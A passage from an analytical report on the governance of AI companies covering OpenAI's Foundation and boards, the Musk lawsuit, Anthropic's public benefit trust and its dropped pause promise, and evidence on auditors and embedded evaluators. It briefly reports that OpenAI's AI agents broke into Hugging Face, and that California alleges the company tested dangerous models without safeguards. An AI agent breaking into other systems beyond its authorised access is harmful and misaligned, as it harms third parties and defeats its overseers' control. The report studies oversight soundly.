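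The report card also claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since it changed its mission. OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the memorandum existed. The other two, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, closed after the memorandum. The report card's longer account spreads the four closures over about two years. OpenAI described the end of the Mission Alignment team as a routine reorganisation.

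### Who sits on the boards

When the memorandum took effect, every member of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026, OpenAI added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, was joining its board. He does not sit on the company's board.

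The report card accepts that his appointment met the one-year deadline, which was seven weeks away, but suggests that OpenAI appointed him for publicity after its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. But California's text requires "at least one current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could strictly mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Delaware's text just requires two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI now has two.

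Two of the Foundation's eleven directors cannot outvote the other nine, but they can ask questions and put objections on the record, and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real influence, although OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or why.

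The committee consists of part-time directors and may not have its own staff. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, though it had hired several people to make grants. At the same trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The memorandum obliges the company to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The report card wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Under the memorandum's actual terms, the Foundation could demand a team of inspectors, but nine of its directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay for the team.

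Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's conduct against 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant, three as potentially noncompliant, and the other four as partial, uncertain or not yet due. In most of the eight "presumed" cases, outsiders had no evidence either way. For example, the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public. OpenAI's first annual report, due around late October 2026, could supply some of the missing evidence.

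### Alleged conflicts of interest

According to the report card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Altman's holdings in companies that had dealt with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, according to a court filing.

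The campaign calls this a "pattern of self-dealing", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. A director who owns part of a supplier has a conflict of interest, but self-dealing would mean he used his position to get the supplier a contract or better terms. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who approved each contract, whether the interested directors stayed out of the decision, and what rival suppliers offered. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor said Altman had followed OpenAI's policies and been open about his holdings. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not published the details of its own.

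Directors can also have a conflict of interest if their companies are customers, and Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy OpenAI's services. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most of the board is independent if that only means not being an employee. The memorandum's definition is stricter because it also rules out any interest that could compromise a director's judgement, but the company's own board decides whether a director has such an interest.

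### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped fund. By then he had founded a competitor, xAI. He asked the court to remove Altman, reverse the 2025 restructuring, and award damages that news reports put at between $79 billion and $150 billion.

A jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks and less than two hours of deliberation. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Some antitrust claims remained unresolved, and Musk said he would appeal.

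Both sides drew conclusions from the result that the jury had not reached. OpenAI's lawyer said it confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said there was no question that the defendants had stolen a charity.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a mission changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift may have no harm to point to, but one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. Musk testified that suspecting somebody might steal your car is different from knowing that they have. Public officials can watch an organisation year by year and don't depend on one donor's memory or motives. Without them, the main challenge to OpenAI's restructuring would have come from a business rival.

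### Official inquiries and California's lawsuit

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The report card lists a congressional investigation and a letter in which ten attorneys general asked the financial regulator to examine Altman's business dealings. It adds that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, formally demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. These are inquiries, not findings, and most concern harm to users or computer security. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to reopen the deal itself.

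On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

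Bonta sued even though his state's large financial interest in the industry could make an attorney general reluctant to act. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum covers OpenAI's jobs and taxes at length, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay in California.

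The state could also bring its two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, against a company with no charitable owner. Winning them would not show whether the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission. The memorandum could still matter, because it commits OpenAI to giving the attorney general's office timely information about its operations. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

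Legal remedies are awkward when a charity owns part of the defendant. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants court orders, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for the public, and a large enough payment by the company would lower the value of the Foundation's shares. Court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models would also cost the charity something, but they would at least be directed at the danger.

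## Public benefit charters and purpose trusts

A company can also commit itself to a mission without a charity in control, by writing the mission into its charter. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, did this. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), as OpenAI's business now is, but no nonprofit controls it. Instead, a small trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of its directors.

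### What Delaware law requires

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, which has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company. It can name almost any benefit that goes to someone other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. A bakery, for example, could name adult literacy in its town. Anthropic named the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

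The directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts and its own assessment. The company picks the standards itself and needs no outside auditor. It does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

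Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, while in a listed company they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 therefore let far more people sue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, counting the shares outstanding. Two per cent of that is $22 billion, but many pension funds could afford $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares. People whom the company harms may have ordinary legal claims, such as negligence, but they cannot sue the board for neglecting the mission. The attorney general does not have the special responsibility for PBCs that the office has for charities.

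A PBC can also give up its status if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020. Elon Musk's xAI, which had registered as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law, had given up that status by May 2024, but CNBC reported this only in August 2025.

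### Why the duty rarely forces a decision

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors some freedom they would otherwise lack. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had tried to protect its community-service culture from a minority stockholder, eBay. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly disregard the company's value to stockholders. Directors who put an ordinary company up for sale must also generally seek the best price, but a PBC's directors could accept a lower offer from a buyer who would look after the mission.

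But the law gives them almost as much freedom to favour profit. A court will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. Suppose a board learns that its new model might help criminals break into hospital computers, and that a three-month delay would cost $5 billion. If the directors study the evidence before deciding, a stockholder will probably lose a lawsuit over the lost money if they delay, or over the danger if they release the model with extra monitoring.

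Under the Delaware statute, a director can own shares and still count as "disinterested", because owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the mission. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares, including some options, for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave him about $4 billion.

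Courts have had few chances to test any of this. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* calls the law largely uncharted for companies of Anthropic's size, and reports that Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the PBC form lets directors balance public interests against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The company created the trust to fill this gap.

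### How Anthropic's trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Trustees of a purpose trust hold property for a purpose instead, so there are no such people to sue them. In 2022, the owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a purpose trust and all its other shares to a nonprofit, so no investor now has a claim on the profits. Anthropic's trust is in a much weaker position, because the company has outside investors and the trust controls only some of the votes.

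Someone must be able to enforce a purpose trust. Under the arrangements Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, this power went to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The trustees have a duty to the company's mission, but those who can take them to court have a financial interest in the company.

The trust acts through a special class of stock, one of five that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. (Form S-1 is the document that a company files with the American financial regulator before selling shares to the public.)

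| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with an exception for one seat | No |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
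| E | Employees other than co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Class T stock pays nothing, so the trustees do not lose money when a safety measure lowers the share price. The OpenAI Foundation can lose money when this happens at OpenAI.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. The trust used this power slowly. Anthropic expected the first appointment in autumn 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, did not join until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, joined in early 2026, bringing the trust's appointees to four of the seven directors.

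That majority lasted only weeks, because Kreps resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's rules before its listing. The board then consisted of the three remaining appointees, the Amodeis and a director whom investors had chosen. If it split evenly, the chief executive would normally cast the deciding vote. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to.

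Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, for one-year terms. Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports Stubbs's appointment from October. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. This difference matters if trustees have to judge a technical argument against the company's own experts.

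Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions. Loops found that these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A warning gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, but not a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. If it can, it probably has to do so through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise concludes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

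### The founders' share and the seventh seat

The balance of power at Anthropic changed as the company prepared for its stock-market listing. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the registration statement and found no founder share in the first. Anthropic later added one, called the Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company issues, and it has no fixed expiry date. If the founders disagree about how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the other shares.

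The founders can therefore choose the three directors that stockholders elect, and the trust alone chooses three more. According to Head Topics, the trust also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. Press reports that the trust "elects four of seven" directors omit this condition. Thezvi also noticed from the filing that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

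This condition could decide a serious dispute. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trust wants to stop them. The trust can count on three votes at most, so it seems unable to win a majority against united founders unless the seventh director is willing to oppose them. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust cannot replace that director without the committee's agreement. If the seat is vacant and the two sides cannot agree on a candidate, the board may be stuck at three votes each. The trust can still do a good deal when there is no such dispute, by choosing three capable directors and helping to choose a fourth.

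Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but exempts companies that someone controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

Stockholders' power to overrule the trust has also changed. Anthropic originally said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2024 a critic on an online forum complained that the company had not published the thresholds, and worried that big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach them. The pre-listing certificate that loops examined had no such override. It required the trust's consent to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares, so loops inferred that any override must be in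 the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

On thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Amazon and Google cannot, because their shares are non-voting, although each stake was worth over $100 billion at the offer price. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The 2024 criticism was reasonable at the time, but the main threat to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company.

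One argument for such an override is that nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, so without it, five people who made a terrible mistake could stay in charge of the trust. Weighting employees' votes by their charitable pledges may also favour staff who care about the mission. However, the OpenAI board lost its fight with Sam Altman in 2023 largely because the staff took his side. At Anthropic, popular founders in the same position would have a formal procedure for using their staff's support.

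The override and the seventh seat may also affect how easily Anthropic could give up its PBC status. Under Delaware's default rule, the founders' 50.1% could win the stockholder vote, but the board would have to propose the change first. The three directors the trust alone chooses could not block the proposal without a fourth vote. Anthropic's charter can set stricter terms than the default, and The Standard reports that the public-benefit provisions would bind directors even if the trust's stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

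### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test its models and what safeguards it will use. In the first version, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with the danger. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now expects to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe serious.

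Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. Tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done little to set common rules. The strongest security measures might be impossible for one company alone. Most importantly, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

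Critics replied that competitors existed in 2023 too, and that the promise had been valuable because it would hold even when stopping would hurt the company. A company with a comfortable lead loses much less by waiting. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw some sense in the change but took it as evidence that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

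The signs of drift described earlier give a mixed result. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at the time, and one main reason for it was new information about the problem, namely that the company's tests were weak. But another main reason concerned rivals, and the company's staff and investors gained from avoiding a pause. The new commitment is also harder to check. Outsiders could at least try to establish whether a safeguard was in place, but whether Anthropic has a "significant lead" depends largely on its own judgement. The risk reports partly make up for this by giving outsiders more to examine.

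The public knows little about the trust's part in the decision. Under the policy then in force, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees were entitled to advise on them but could not veto them. The trust had probably chosen three of the six directors at the time, though loops had to infer this in Liddell's case. The trustees are not known to have objected. They may have agreed that pausing alone would do more harm than good, or been unwilling to confront the founders. Either would have produced the same result, so the episode is a poor test of the trust's independence. It would have been a much better test if the trustees' advice had been published.

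The episode shows a limit of the design, because the promise to pause was in a company policy that the board could rewrite, not in the certificate of incorporation. A rule in the certificate would have been harder to change, but it would also have locked in thresholds that Anthropic's researchers came to think were badly chosen. A compromise would be to keep the details in the policy but require the trust's consent to weaken it.

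On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He attached no condition about competitors. But thezvi concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down alone, although it would accept evaluators inside the company. Investors bought their shares on the basis of that filing, and a chief executive's statement is hard to enforce.

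### Ben & Jerry's under its owners

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has long had a protected mission. It campaigned on social causes from early on, and in 2000 its board sold it to the consumer-goods company Unilever for $326 million. In 2012 the legal scholars Antony Page and Robert Katz disputed the common claim that the law forced the directors to sell. They argued that the company had strong takeover defences and that Vermont law let directors consider interests other than the stockholders'. If they are right, the directors chose to sell even though they already had much of the freedom that a public benefit charter gives.

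The sale agreement gave Ben & Jerry's an independent board responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board's members largely choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

The company went on campaigning for two decades under this arrangement. The most serious conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. In June 2022, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued sales in the territories. The independent board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December.

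The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had prevented it from making public statements about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive over his support for the social mission. At the end of 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum's new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on service, made the chair and two other members of the independent board ineligible to continue.

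The independent board had a contract about the mission that it could take to court, which Anthropic's trustees may lack. But lawsuits are slow, and Unilever could sell a business in the meantime. The board also had no say over who ran Unilever, whereas Anthropic's trust helps to choose Anthropic's directors and so should be able to intervene earlier. Both protections are weakest when the people who run the business strongly disagree with the people who guard the mission. An independent board can also misjudge what the mission requires. Many customers thought the 2021 decision was wrong, and Unilever could claim to be protecting the brand.

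### Google DeepMind, which has no lock

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also says it exists to benefit humanity, but no trust or charter protects this aim. When Google bought DeepMind, then an independent British company, in 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board, whose membership it never made public. The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, including a structure resembling a nonprofit's. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

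In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Like Anthropic's promise to pause, the pledge was part of a voluntary policy, and Google could drop it without anyone else's consent.

Even without a formal lock, someone at a company can still be able to protect its mission. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes that together give them a majority at Alphabet. They could in principle insist on an expensive safety measure even if every other stockholder objected. Anthropic's founders now have a similar power through their Class F share. The mission is protected this way only as long as the founders want to protect it.

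### Separating structure from market pressure

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the industry. She argues that the three companies differ in legal form but all "ultimately move to the beat of the market", resolving any conflict in favour of their financial interests. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which keeps the companies dependent on investors.

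The financial pressure on Anthropic is large. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was just under $17 billion. A board considering a pause would have to weigh those bills, and its duty to balance requires it to take stockholders' interests seriously.

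However, "any conflict" is too strong. Within days of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic may have gained some customers and recruits by refusing, but it took a commercial risk. The company had the same charter and trust when it made both decisions, so its legal structure alone cannot explain why they differed.

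A comparison of three companies also cannot show that structure makes no difference. Suppose a company with a strong structure puts its mission ahead of commercial interests in 30% of conflicts between them, and a company with a weak structure does so in 10%. If outsiders observe five independent conflicts at each company, the chance that all five decisions are commercial is 17% under the strong structure and 59% under the weak one. A wholly commercial record is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely under the weak structure. The real evidence is even less informative, because outsiders rarely hear about a product that a director persuaded the company to abandon.

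The three companies also differ in their founders, customers and funding, not only in their legal form. Google can pay for its research from its huge advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI have raised enormous sums from investors. Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but the need for money can change the structure itself. OpenAI removed its profit caps under pressure from investors, and Anthropic created its founder share while preparing to sell stock. If a company weakens its safeguards and becomes more commercial in the same year, the first change may not have caused the second.

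Lévesque's comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that none of these structures has reliably overcome the pressure to raise money. It doesn't show whether Google would behave better with a trust, or whether Anthropic would behave worse without one. Researchers could learn more by comparing decisions that all three companies face at about the same time, such as how long to delay a release after discovering the same kind of security flaw. They would need to know what each delay cost and who argued for it, which companies usually keep private.

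## Boards, auditors and outside inspectors

Companies keep much about their decisions private, so someone outside management has to be able to examine them. This overseer may be a board of directors, an auditor who checks the organisation's claims about itself, or a government inspector. Any overseer needs information about what the organisation is doing, the expertise to understand it, enough independence to report it honestly, and the power to change it.

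### How oversight fails

A board with full legal powers can still lack information. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to one of them.

Information is of little use to people who cannot interpret it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment firm between 1992 and 2008. According to the agency's inspector general, its often inexperienced staff examined the firm several times but never properly checked with outsiders whether Madoff's trades had taken place. The trades were fictitious, and the fraud cost his clients billions of dollars.

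Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had both the information and the expertise to judge the energy company's accounts. But in 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

An overseer may also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors, who had the legal power to make the bank fix its problems, had not done so quickly enough.

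A rough calculation shows that one weakness can make an overseer ineffective. Suppose an overseer has an 80% chance each of seeing a problem, understanding it, reporting it honestly and getting it fixed. The overseer then succeeds 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If the chance of an honest report falls to 10%, success falls to 5%, and even perfect information, expertise and power would raise it only to 10%. In practice these chances affect one another, because managers have little reason to answer questions from someone who has no power over them.

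### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

Some of the best evidence on audits comes from an experiment on village roads in Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied over 600 road projects, of which the government would normally have audited about 4%. In roughly half of the villages, officials knew that their project would be audited and that the auditors would report their findings to an open village meeting.

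Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. Engineers dug into each road to see how much rock and gravel it contained, and estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into it. Olken then compared their estimates with what the village said it had spent. Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%.

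The auditors came from a government agency that many people considered corrupt, according to *Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the research. Their audits still led villages to put more materials into their roads, and the savings more than covered the cost of the audits. An imperfect overseer can therefore be worth having, at least when the people it inspects neither choose nor pay it.

About a fifth of the money still went missing even when everyone knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which are a poor basis for prosecuting anyone. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to a form the auditors were not checking.

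Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This had little effect on average. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A likely reason is that labourers know what they earned but would need an engineer to tell them that a road has too little gravel.

A later analysis suggests that the two kinds of monitoring can interfere with each other, so adding an overseer can increase oversight by less than expected. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that involving villagers considerably reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but that the effect vanished where there was one. Villagers may have stopped watching because they thought the auditors would do it.

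### Why the auditor's paymaster matters

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, unlike the Indonesian villages, paid their auditors. The law required the plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that tested a different system. Of 473 plants, 233 used the new system and the rest kept the old one, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes.

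The researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a clean report.

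Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that auditors under the old system knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to.

The reason is easy to work out. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of m a year from a client and expects to keep the client for n more years if the report is favourable. A false report carries a penalty of F if somebody catches it, which happens with probability q. Honesty then pays only if

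qF > mn.

If an auditor earns £1,000 a year, expects five more years of work and has a 2% chance of being caught in a false report, the penalty must exceed £250,000 to deter one. With random assignment, the auditor's next client no longer depends on what they said about the last one, so they have no future income to protect and even a small penalty is enough. Independent checks also reduce the penalty needed, because they raise the chance of discovery.

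Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second inspector can measure the same chimney against the same limit. Much of what people want to know about an AI company has no agreed unit of measurement, so two honest inspectors may disagree.

### Independent directors

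An independent director is one who does not work for the company and has no significant business with it. Investors and stock exchanges have pressed companies for decades to appoint more independent directors, but researchers have found only weak links between having more of them and company performance.

Dan Dalton and colleagues (1998) pooled 54 studies of board composition, covering 159 samples, and found no meaningful relationship between the share of outside directors and financial results. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) compared 934 large American companies and reached much the same conclusion. They also found that unprofitable companies tend to add independent directors, which could hide any benefit those directors bring, but they saw no sign that performance improved afterwards.

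One explanation is that formal independence is a poor guide to real independence. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies and found that 87% were independent by the usual definition. When they also took account of social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or home region, the figure fell to 62%. Boards without these ties paid chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results.

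Another explanation is that outside directors help only if they can find out what is happening in the company. After Enron's collapse, new American rules forced many companies to add outside directors. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) used this change to test whether adding outsiders affects performance. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at companies where information was hard to obtain. The average effect across both groups was close to zero.

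These studies mostly measure profit or share prices, so they reveal little about whether independent directors protect a mission. A director with no ties to management may still think shareholders come first. The studies are still a reason to doubt any company that cites its number of independent directors as proof of good oversight.

### The case against outside inspection

Managers often object that outsiders know too little and slow down useful work. Duchin and his colleagues' results give this some support, and so does another experiment in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers reported that when the state's regulator roughly doubled its inspections at a random set of plants, inspectors found more violations but average pollution barely fell. The regulator had already been using its local knowledge to visit the worst polluters, so most of the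 extra inspections went to plants with smaller problems that it was unlikely to punish.

Delay costs money too. Suppose that inspecting each new product delays it at a cost of $50 million, that 2% of products have a serious flaw, and that inspectors catch half of these. Inspection then prevents one disaster per hundred products at a cost of $5 billion, which is worthwhile if the average disaster would do more than $5 billion of harm. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, inspection would look worthwhile to its managers only if the average disaster would do more than $50 billion of harm. The managers may sincerely believe that inspectors waste everyone's time, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

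The objection is therefore a better argument for well-informed inspectors who concentrate on serious risks than for letting companies inspect themselves. Insiders do know more about their company, but they may hide what they know, as Enron's managers did.

### Inspection of AI companies in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators are specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's.

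Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and one of them, Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six companies agreed to outside audits in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The European Commission has inspection powers under the EU AI Act.

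| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can stop | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, if it follows Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Nothing directly | October 2026 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Nothing directly | Early December 2026, for six weeks |
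| Accord auditors | Each company | Each company | Whether safety controls work | Nothing directly | Companies to hire them by 31 December 2026 |
| European Commission | The Commission | Public funds | Documents and, where necessary, the model itself | The sale or release of a model in the EU | Powers took effect on 2 August 2026 |

### What the evaluators can see

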